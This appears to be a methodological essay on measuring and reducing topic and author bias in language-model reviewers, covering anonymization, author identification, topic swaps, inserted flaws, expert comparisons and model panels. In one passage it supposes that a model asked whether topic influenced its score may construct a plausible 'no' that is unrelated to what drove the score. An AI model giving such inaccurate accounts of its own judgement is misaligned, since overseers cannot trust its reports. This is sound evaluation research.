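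Removing names and numbers from a text can make a model's predictions less accurate. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate the risk that a company's credit rating would fall within a year. Its estimates predicted downgrades better when it read the original transcripts than when it read versions with names and numbers replaced by codes. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

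Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. At a retailer close to bankruptcy, this suggests deeper trouble, but at a profitable technology company it may suggest careful cost control. Hiding the company and the number makes the two announcements identical. When the researchers restored one kind of information at a time, numbers and the names of companies and executives recovered much more of the lost accuracy than place names did, but no single kind recovered all of it.

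The model also rated ten risk factors and quoted a passage in support of each rating. About 41% of the loss came from missing or different evidence, and the other 59% from passages the model still cited but interpreted differently.

An evaluator who blinds a paper should keep its numbers where possible. The case for keeping names is weaker. A company's reputation can help a forecaster predict a downgrade, but a reviewer often needs to set an author's reputation aside.

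### Recognizing a text

Replacing names with codes is useful only if the model can't work out what the codes stand for. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work in which models recalled historical economic figures despite masking and instructions not to use later knowledge. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) codes the names of subsidiaries and products as well as companies, since a product's name can reveal its maker.

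An evaluator can test whether names are well hidden by asking other models to guess them. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten leading models tried to identify the company behind each of 200 coded extracts of stock-market data. The best model included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, which the study describes as close to random guessing.

Papers are harder to disguise. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six out of ten recent research articles, even though the journal published them after the model's training data ended. Howell and colleagues explain that the titles and authors were already in that data from earlier drafts and press coverage. They altered the titles and abstracts and repeated the test until the model no longer named the authors.

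### Recognizing an author

A model may also recognize the author of a text it has never seen. Online discussions call this ability "truesight". *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (Gwern, 2023) collects papers on related abilities and evidence of truesight, much of which consists of posts about a single writer.

Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,441 words of one unpublished novel but from as few as 124 words of a eulogy. Stevens (2026), who describes himself as a very minor internet personality, says in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude reliably identified him too, in a private chat with his custom instructions cleared.

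These reports show that a model can recognize a writer, but not how often it does. The writers chose their own texts, and people the model recognizes have more reason to post about it. Comments on *Claude doesn't know who you are* also describe different results from different versions of Claude. The post *Truesight* proposes a more systematic test, with masked names, paraphrased texts and separate checks for memorized material.

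The strongest controlled evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to name the writers of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, but one of the researchers had access to the reviews as a former program co-chair. The models received one review at a time, without internet access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

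Recognition depends heavily on a model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 each reviewer's name separately and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. A model is therefore much less likely to recognize an unknown student than a prominent researcher.

Writing style is only one of the clues a model can use to identify an author. In a test on 34 recent language-processing papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one author for 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Part of the increase may be due to different instructions, because the researchers asked who works on the problem for the two shorter inputs and who wrote the paper for the full text.

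*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the correct author first 42% of the time, while 20 graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, so the comparison with people exaggerates how well the model did.

Much of the model's success at identifying authors in Gloire and Mitra's tests seems to come from matching a paper's topic to a person's field. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, the model narrowed the list to an average of 1.82 people and included the true author 84% of the time. In the hardest test, where the other candidates worked on the most similar topics, it narrowed five candidates to an average of 2.78 and included the author 51.5% of the time. Picking that many at random would include the author 56% of the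 time (2.78/5). This test therefore gives little support to Gloire and Mitra's conclusion that the way researchers frame problems identifies them even among experts on the same subject.

Rewriting a text can hide its style but not its content. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to suppress each writer's habits in blogs and reviews, which cut the F1 scores of author-identification programs by 60–70%. In Desai and colleagues' test, paraphrasing lowered the identification rate for a set of private peer reviews from about 41% to 15%. For papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Paraphrasing a paper before a quality review is also risky, since *LLM-REVal* found that it can raise the paper's score.

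All these tests asked the model to identify someone. They don't show that a model identifies the author when its task is to review the text, or that its guess would affect the score.

### Authors and institutions

Experiments that name the author show that identity can affect a score. Howell and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same ten articles, now disguised, attributed to different authors. They combined 40 invented names with four real universities, two with high prestige (Harvard and Stanford) and two with low prestige. The model acted as an editor and as a reviewer, and each request went to a fresh instance. They repeated each combination 50 times and collected 80,000 answers per question, plus 500 for articles without an author.

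Identifying the author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall rate of 6.7%. The analysis has separate terms for prestige, gender and race, so this figure seems to describe a White man at Harvard or Stanford rather than an average author. A low-prestige university lowered the editor's quality scores by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The effect of prestige on rejections was less certain.

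These are small shifts from one model, and all ten articles had already appeared in a leading journal. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them rejected, changing only the author details. Most pairs of ratings were tied, but when they differed, the higher rating usually went to the stronger university. For accepted papers, GPT-4o Mini gave the stronger university the higher rating in 15.3% of comparisons and the weaker one in 6.2%. Ratings also more often favored authors with 100 publications in top venues than authors with none, and generally favored senior researchers over undergraduates. One review treated affiliation as evidence: "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

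Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report a hidden bias. For the accepted papers, Ministral 8B's final ratings favored the stronger university in only 4.3% of comparisons, but its average ratings, calculated from the probability of each possible score, favored it in 68.6%. The researchers calculated these averages to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win, and the 68.6% doesn't mean that the hidden bias is large.

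An evaluator should remove author and institution fields, career details and publication records, even when the topic has to stay visible. Self-citations can also reveal who wrote a text. In Desai and colleagues' set of published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Replacing a self-citation with a neutral code removes an obvious clue, but a reviewer then can't check whether the cited work supports the claim.

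## How can the effect of topic be separated from quality?

Thelwall's word counts show which subjects get higher scores, and coded names show how much a name contributes, but neither method compares texts of known, equal quality on different topics. An evaluator can get closer to that comparison by having the model score a topic without its text, rewriting one study on several subjects, inserting the same flaws into texts on each subject, or comparing the model's scores with experts'.

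### Scoring the topic without the text

In a topic-only baseline, one fresh instance of the model reads a neutral description of a report's subject, such as "a questionnaire study of students' sleep", and estimates the report's score. Another fresh instance scores the full report. After repeating this for many reports, the evaluator calculates how well the topic-only scores predict the full-report scores. Using titles instead of neutral descriptions could also reveal how a study was done, through words such as "pilot" or "randomized".

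This test has a precedent in natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. Yet in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a program trained only on the hypotheses was right 69.4% of the time on SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 88.3% for one trained on both sentences. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

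The people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradictory hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the word "not" is a clue to the answer.

A program that sees both the premise and the hypothesis may not rely on such clues in the hypothesis. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tests this by editing premises so that the correct answer changes while the hypothesis and its clues stay the same. It finds that programs trained on both sentences can still use the premise to override the clues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some programs do rely on the clues, depending on the task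 and the data.

A further problem with model reviewers is that topics can differ in real quality, so an unbiased reviewer can show a higher correlation between topic-only and full scores than a biased one. Suppose the topic-only score is higher for virus reports than for questionnaire reports in the three invented situations from the first section. In situation A, where the reviewer scores every report correctly, the topic-only score correlates with the full score at 0.41. In situation B, where the reports are equally good and the topic causes the whole gap in scores, the correlation is 0.38. In situation C, the correlation is zero, although every questionnaire report loses 0.4 points relative to an equally good virus report.

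A topic-only baseline is an easy way to find out which topics a model scores highly when given only the topic, but it can't show whether a reviewer is biased. To show bias, the evaluator also needs a measure of quality and must check whether the reviewer's scores tend to err in the direction of its topic-only scores.

### Rewriting one study on several subjects

A topic swap compares texts that are designed to be equal in quality but differ in topic. The evaluator takes one study design, with its sample, analysis, result and limits, and writes it up twice, once as virus research and once as a survey of students. People who know each subject then check that the two versions are equally sound, without seeing the model's scores. Several fresh instances of the model score each version with the same instructions and settings. The virus version's score minus the survey version's score, averaged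 over many designs, estimates b(virus) − b(questionnaire).

The equivalence check is the weakest point of a topic swap. A sample of 200 may be large in one field and small in another, and a correlation of 0.3 may be interesting in psychology but useless for calibrating a laboratory instrument. Originality is even harder to transfer, since a routine method in one field can be new in another. Topic swaps therefore test judgements of rigour better than judgements of originality or importance.

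Using a language model to write the versions can introduce another difference. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), programs that saw only the hypotheses also did well on model-written data, so model-written text can contain clues to the correct label. If the writing model is more fluent about viruses, a reviewer may reward the fluency. The evaluator should also write half of the original designs about each subject, because otherwise every survey might be a rewritten text and every virus report an original.

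Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, provide a useful template, although they varied author information instead of topic. Four models scored abstracts from five fields with and without author details such as an invented CV, using a separate session for each scoring. At temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in a model's output, two runs of every experiment gave identical results.

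Identical scores on repeated runs indicate no random variation, but they don't show how much a harmless rewording would change the score. The evaluator should therefore also compare the scores of two versions on the same subject. If the scores of two virus versions differ as much as those of a virus version and a survey version, the swap hasn't shown a topic effect.

The number of pairs needed depends on how much the scores vary. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual approximation is

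n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_D² + 2σ_R²/k) / δ²

Here n is the number of pairs, k is the number of reviews of each version, and δ is the smallest topic effect worth detecting. σ_R is the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same text. σ_D is the standard deviation of the topic difference across pairs, including variation from imperfect rewriting.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.2 points, σ_R = 0.5 and σ_D = 0.4. With one review of each version, the evaluator needs 130 pairs and 260 reviews. With five reviews of each version, the evaluator needs only 52 pairs but 520 reviews. The second option is probably better, because checking a pair costs more than running a model. Even with unlimited repeats, the evaluator would need 32 pairs, because repeats don't reduce the variation between pairs.

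Repeated reviews of one text don't count as separate texts in the analysis. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of how model reviewers check whether documents are up to date, treats the item, not the model call, as the unit of analysis.

Real essay scores give similar sample sizes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared scores for the same essays before and after a change of model version, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger score shifts, which ranged from 45 to 133 points. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

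### Inserting the same flaws

An evaluator can also take sound texts on each topic, insert one known flaw into a copy of each, and ask fresh instances which texts have a serious flaw. The kinds of flaw should be the same on every topic. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples. One changes a speed-up from 2.25× to 2.5× in one place while the results still report 2.25×. Another changes a statement that a program was trained and tested on separate data to say that it used the same data for both.

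Testing reviewers on sound texts is as important as testing them on flawed ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the result doesn't show how much of that success came from a readiness to criticize.

Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that the reviewer perceives some amount of evidence for a flaw in each text and flags the text if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence in flawed texts and in sound texts, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the share of flawed texts that the reviewer flags and FA the share of sound texts that it flags. As *Sensitivity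 or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, when both kinds of text have the same spread,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A negative c means the reviewer flags texts readily. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Flawed texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | Correct verdicts, if half the texts are flawed | d′ | c |
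|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Topic B | 93% | 42% | 75.5% | 1.68 | −0.64 |

For topic A, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.20) is −0.842. Their difference, d′, is 1.68, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is 0. For topic B, z(0.93) is 1.476 and z(0.42) is −0.202, so d′ is again 1.68, but c is −0.64.

The reviewer distinguishes flawed texts from sound ones equally well on both topics, but it flags texts on topic B more readily. It therefore appears better at topic B if only the flawed texts are counted, and worse if overall accuracy is used. The same rates would result if the reviewer needed less evidence to flag a text on topic B or if it rated every text on that topic as somewhat more flawed, and either would be a topic effect.

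The suspicion might be rational outside the test. To maximize its number of correct verdicts, a reviewer should set c = ln(P(sound)/P(flawed)) / d′. A criterion of −0.64 would therefore be ideal if about 74% of texts on topic B were flawed, but in this test only half are.

The separation is only approximate for language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes designed to shift a model's criterion (c) also changed its sensitivity (d′) by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. Changing the order of the answer options moved c by an average of 0.78, more than the gap between topics A and B. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so an evaluator has to use the same prompt for every topic. The temperature should also stay fixed, because Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that raising it changed both sensitivity and criterion.

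Showing that sensitivity is equal across topics takes far more texts than showing that the criterion differs. At the invented rates, with 100 flawed and 100 sound texts per topic, the 95% margin of error is about 0.3 for the difference in c and 0.6 for the difference in d′. The evaluator could be confident that the criterion differs, but not that the sensitivities are equal. Narrowing the margin for d′ to 0.2 would take about 900 texts of each kind per topic.

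Small tests can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count, as *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) does. A reviewer that flags all 20 flawed texts then gets a rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

False alarms cause a more serious problem if the supposedly sound texts have flaws. If published papers on topic B are weaker, some of the 42% may be correct criticisms rather than false alarms, and the test will count a real difference in quality as suspicion of the topic. People therefore have to check the originals. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses matched decoys alongside real faults. A decoy resembles a fault but leaves the text correct, so it shows whether a reviewer is reacting only to a feature that the two share.

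Flaws must also be equally hard to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine-learning papers. On astrophysics, one system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught 53.3% of numerical errors but only 8.9% of citation errors. If one topic had more citation errors than another, the reviewer would seem less capable on that topic. Even with this many errors, the overall detection rates had margins of error of about 6 percentage points.

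The same edit may not be equally easy to detect on every topic. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) used the same program to damage good answers in four languages, then had a small model choose between the original and damaged versions. The model chose the original 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili. But one kind of damage removed capitalized words and similar names, and Hindi has no capital letters, so the damage may have differed between languages. Each language also had only ten original answers. Because both answers in each pair were in the same language, the test couldn't detect a general preference for one language.

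Flaws that are very hard to detect can hide topic differences. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found the inserted error in only 27% of 115 papers. A reviewer that misses nearly every flaw on both topics will have similar detection rates for each, even if it treats the topics very differently.

### Comparing the model with experts

Where experts have already scored the texts, an evaluator can test for a topic effect without rewriting anything. The simplest regression is

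S = α + βE + γT + error

Here S is the model's score, E is the expert's score, and T is 1 for virus reports and 0 for questionnaire reports. γ is the difference between the model's scores for the two topics among reports with the same expert score. It equals the difference in topic priors only if the expert score measures quality accurately and impartially.

Random error in the expert scores can create a topic effect where none exists. In situation A, virus reports have an average quality of 2.8, questionnaire reports average 2.4, and the model scores every report correctly. If 70% of the variation in expert scores within each topic reflects real quality and the rest is noise, the noise lowers β from 1 to 0.7. The regression then attributes only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 points of the gap to quality and the remaining 0.12 to topic, so the model appears to favor virus research even though its scores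 are correct.

Scores from a second, independent expert can correct this. The correlation between the two experts' scores within a topic estimates the share of variation that reflects quality, here 0.7. Dividing β by 0.7 restores it to 1 and removes the false topic effect. A value of 0.7 is realistic for essays, since the correlations between trained raters in Sunkavalli's English data ranged from 0.62 to 0.77.

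Sunkavalli shows that a single human score can mislead. Twelve models seemed to overrate the weakest fifth of a set of Portuguese essays by 62 points and underrate the strongest fifth by 216. Some of this apparent bias was an artifact, because many of the essays with the highest human scores got them partly by chance. In the English data, Sunkavalli grouped essays by one rater's score and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained in two of the four essay sets, vanished in one and reversed in one.

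A second expert doesn't help if both experts have the same preference. If they score questionnaire reports 0.3 too low, an unbiased model will seem to favor them by 0.3.

Educational testers have long dealt with this problem. A question shows differential item functioning if students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a mathematics question about cricket scores may be easier for students who know the game. Testers usually match students by total score and compare the groups' answers to each question. In a test of a model reviewer, the text's topic corresponds to the student's group, its quality to the student's ability, and the reviewer's verdict to the student's answer.

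The desired property is measurement invariance, for which *Position* (2025), a paper on the use of human tests for AI, gives a formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the quality being measured, and g is the group, here the topic. This condition is slightly stronger than topic independence, which requires only that average scores be equal. Testers also distinguish a uniform shift from a shift that varies with ability. Adding an E × T term to the regression tests for the second kind, which would occur if a reviewer penalized good questionnaire studies more than poor ones.

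Matching by total score has the same weakness as matching by expert score. If every question favors the same group, the total favors it too, and comparing students with equal totals hides the bias.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the version of this method that tests raters, called differential rater functioning, to nine models. The models rated the hatefulness of up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting. For each step up the rating scale, the researchers fitted

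log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

The left side is the log odds of choosing rating k over the next lower one. θ is the comment's hatefulness on a scale derived from human ratings, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the model's general tendency to avoid high ratings, and τ_k is the threshold for that step. β is the model's additional tendency to avoid high ratings when a comment targets a particular group, and it would be zero for a rater that treats all targets alike.

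Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had a β significantly different from zero. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human-based scale predicted. This comparison comes close to isolating a topic effect, although it holds hatefulness fixed instead of quality. It also depends on the human scale, and Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier evidence that people rate comments differently when their own group is the target.

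Results from essay scoring are more reassuring. Sunkavalli's twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays on eight exam prompts, three times each. Differences in how individual models treated particular prompts accounted for only 1.0% of the variation in scores, or a typical shift of about 16 points out of 1,000. Differences in the models' general strictness accounted for 16.7%, or about 64 points. But a preference shared by all the models would appear in the overall effect of the prompt, which accounted for 3.5% and also includes real differences in essay quality. Exam prompts that call for the same kind of essay also probably differ less from each other than virus research does from student surveys.

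### Asking the model

Asking the model after its review whether the topic influenced it yields only weak evidence, although it would be much easier. A topic effect is the difference between the score a report received and the score it would have received if it had been about another subject, and the session contains only the first score. The model can construct a plausible answer from the report and its own review, whatever produced the score. It may also have learned that impartial reviewers are supposed to answer "no".

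Fixing the problem a model gives as its reason for a judgment doesn't always change how it judges. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that models often cited missing labels when they rejected correct work, but some kept rejecting correct work after the researchers supplied the labels.

An evaluator can test a model's answers about whether topic affected its scores by swapping the topic of each text and scoring both versions many times. The evaluator then asks the model whether the topic mattered and compares its answers for pairs whose scores differed with its answers for pairs whose scores didn't. If "yes" is equally common in both groups, the answers contain no information about the effect. A single "yes" may still suggest a topic worth testing.

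### Searching for biases automatically

All these tests start with a suspected bias. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) instead searches automatically for biases that nobody has listed. The search starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other, and a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers.

1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the listed biases while trying to keep it wrong.
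2. The model under test chooses between the answers and explains its choice.
3. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, because Lai and colleagues consider the first explanations insufficient to reveal its biases.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges similar ones.
5. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to appeal to each proposed bias. If the model's error rate rises, the bias joins the list and the search continues.

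The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. Ten biases from the smallest model also helped mislead larger ones. On difficult pairs built with these biases, GPT-4o chose the worse answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% on the original set. Lai and colleagues had kept only pairs that fooled another model, so the higher figure doesn't represent ordinary reviewing.

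The threshold for confirming a bias is very low, since any rise in the error rate counts. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" was confirmed as a bias with an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 36.7% on the original pairs. That is a difference of two or three pairs out of 620, and the error rate on the original pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% across rounds of the search. The rewriting also made a small share of the wrong answers correct, so choosing them was no longer a mistake.

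BiasScope can suggest biases related to content. In one run, the teacher model described Mistral 7B's assumption that a pufferfish was unfit for public office as "speciesism". But BiasScope can't detect a general preference for a topic, because both answers in a pair address the same question, so the preference cancels out.

To find topic effects, the teacher would have to rewrite a text to be about another subject, and the model would have to score each version separately. The search could cover hundreds of subjects, and people would check whether the versions with the largest score differences are really equivalent. With so many subjects, some large differences would arise by chance, so each would need a second test on new texts.

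## How should fresh instances be used when topic may affect the verdict?

The usual way to steady a model reviewer is to run it several times and average the scores. This reduces random error but leaves a topic prior untouched. If a fresh instance's scores for one report vary from run to run with variance σ², the average of n runs has

expected value = E[S | q] + b(t)

variance = σ²/n

Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, gives the same warning about model reviewers in general: repetition averages out randomness but doesn't fix systematic bias.

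Averaging scores over repeated runs can make a topic prior more decisive. Suppose that a virus report has an expected score of 3.2, an equally good questionnaire report has 2.8, and single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The virus report gets the higher score about 71% of the time with one run each, 90% with five runs each, and 99.8% with 25. Averaging reduces the noise that gave the questionnaire report a chance of scoring higher.

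### Panels of different models

Models from different companies might favor different topics, so an evaluator could average their scores and hope that the preferences cancel. Suppose that each of m models has topic offsets b(t) that vary across topics with variance τ², and that the offsets of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average offset is then

(1/m²) × [mτ² + m(m − 1)ρτ²] = τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

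If the offsets were unrelated (ρ = 0), averaging four models would cut the variance to a quarter. If ρ = 0.6, 70% of the variance remains (0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7). The typical size of an offset, which is the square root of its variance, then shrinks by only 16%, for instance from 0.20 points to 0.17. Even averaging an unlimited number of models would leave 60% of the variance.

Several studies have measured how strongly models' errors correlate on individual questions or texts. The correlation between topic offsets may differ, but these results give a rough idea of it.

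*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. In a second task, which is closer to reviewing, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. A model's error was its rating minus the human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

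That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because any mistake in the human rating affects both models' measured errors. If the person rated a résumé too low, both models will appear to have rated it too high.

More accurate models made more similar errors. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression on the résumé data predicts a correlation of about 0.74. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Stronger models may have smaller topic offsets, but an evaluator should expect less benefit from mixing them.

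Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on natural language inference, using sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For nine models this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. This is the same calculation as before, since the share of the variance that remains is one divided by the number of effective votes. Choosing one model per company did not help, since those seven models were worth only 1.9 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of these errors are disagreements with a narrow human majority about an ambiguous sentence, but the nine models were still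 worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker dependence between judges. Its ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.21 between them. Differences in model family, prompt style and training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

The table shows how much of the variance in topic offsets would remain if the offsets were as strongly correlated as these errors.

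| Source of the correlation | ρ | 4 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 40% | 28% | 21% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 54% | 45% | 39% |
| Worked example | 0.60 | 70% | 64% | 60% |
| Résumé ratings | 0.65 | 74% | 69% | 65% |

A panel is worth having only if its members' biases differ. Padolsey recommends choosing models by their measured biases instead of their names. For instance, Thelwall's two models disagreed about virus research and machine learning, so averaging their scores would moderate those differences. But both gave questionnaire studies low scores, so the average would also be low.

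### Changing the prompt

An evaluator can also try to make a single model more impartial. The studies discussed here tested other biases, such as preferences for longer answers, formatted text or high numbers, so any conclusions about topic bias are inferences.

Telling the model to ignore the topic is the easiest remedy, but such instructions have unpredictable effects. Padolsey had models choose between two responses and told them to avoid position bias, a preference for a response because of where it appears. The instruction increased the models' preference for the second response by more than 5 percentage points when the responses were labeled (A) and (B), but had different effects with other labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that warnings to ignore an earlier score worked in one setting and failed in another.

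An instruction to ignore the topic also doesn't specify the size or direction of the model's offset, so the model might overcorrect and become too generous towards questionnaire studies. An evaluator can check for this only by repeating a topic swap with and without the instruction.

Detailed scoring criteria, called rubrics, could direct the model's attention to the text's merits. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies against bias on five models. In one test, the models chose the better of two answers in 400 comparisons with known human preferences. A rubric with five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, changed agreement with people by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. The models gave their overall verdict separately, so it didn't have to follow from their scores on the criteria. Calculating the verdict from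 those scores would be a stricter test of the rubric.

Rubrics seem to work better when the criteria are specific. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. For safety questions, the rubric described a correct refusal and penalized unnecessary ones. It raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, from 84.2% to 95.3%. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose by only 1.5 points. The smallest model was less accurate on safety questions with the rubric (44.0%) than without it (47.8%), so a model also needs some ability to apply the criteria.

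When a fresh instance reviews a research report, it may be better to ask whether the authors explain how they chose their sample than whether the study is rigorous. The narrower question probably leaves less room for expectations about the topic to affect the answer. It can't replace a judgement of originality, though, and fields may differ most on originality.

A model may also fail to follow the meaning of a rubric. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the criteria unchanged. A score s on the reversed scale converts back to 6 − s, so a reviewer that follows the descriptions should give the same result with both scales. To allow for noise, the researchers also repeated the test with the original scale and calculated

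deficit = agreement between repeats − agreement after reversal

On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time on a repeat but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed, a deficit of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's deficit was 4.2 points. Across seven models and five benchmarks, 30 of the 35 deficits exceeded the researchers' 2-point threshold. The researchers recommend averaging the scores from both scales.

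This remedy could help with topic bias when the model associates a topic with a particular number, whatever that number means. For example, a model might give questionnaire studies lower numbers because it associates them with the number 2. On the reversed scale a low number is a good score, so the penalty becomes a bonus, and the two cancel in the average. If the model instead judges questionnaire studies to be worse, it penalizes them equally on both scales, and the penalty remains in the average. Reversing the scale could therefore show which of these is happening, although the experiment didn't test this.

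### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao and colleagues found that models judged answers better when they reasoned before choosing one. The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over four categories rose from 79.1% to 89.7%. Combining several verdicts without reasoning raised it only to 80.0% and took three times as much computation, which suggests that most of the model's mistakes were not random. Reasoning also made its verdicts more consistent when the researchers added irrelevant information, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. Average consistency across all the biases they tested rose from about 85% to 91%.

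Soumik's results are less uniform. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. It also reduced Claude's preference for answers with headings, lists and bold text over the same content in plain prose. Claude's score fell from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the formatted version. But reasoning gave GPT-4o, which had shown almost no length preference (−0.04), a preference for longer answers (+0.26).

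Asking models to reason first can also make a panel's errors more alike. When Kohli did this with the nine models, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

Combining remedies doesn't guarantee an improvement. Soumik put a rubric and a reasoning instruction into one prompt and ran it twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 71.0%. But on a benchmark whose wrong answers are designed to look attractive, the same strategy lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. One reason is that disagreements between the two runs counted as ties, even though one answer was clearly better.

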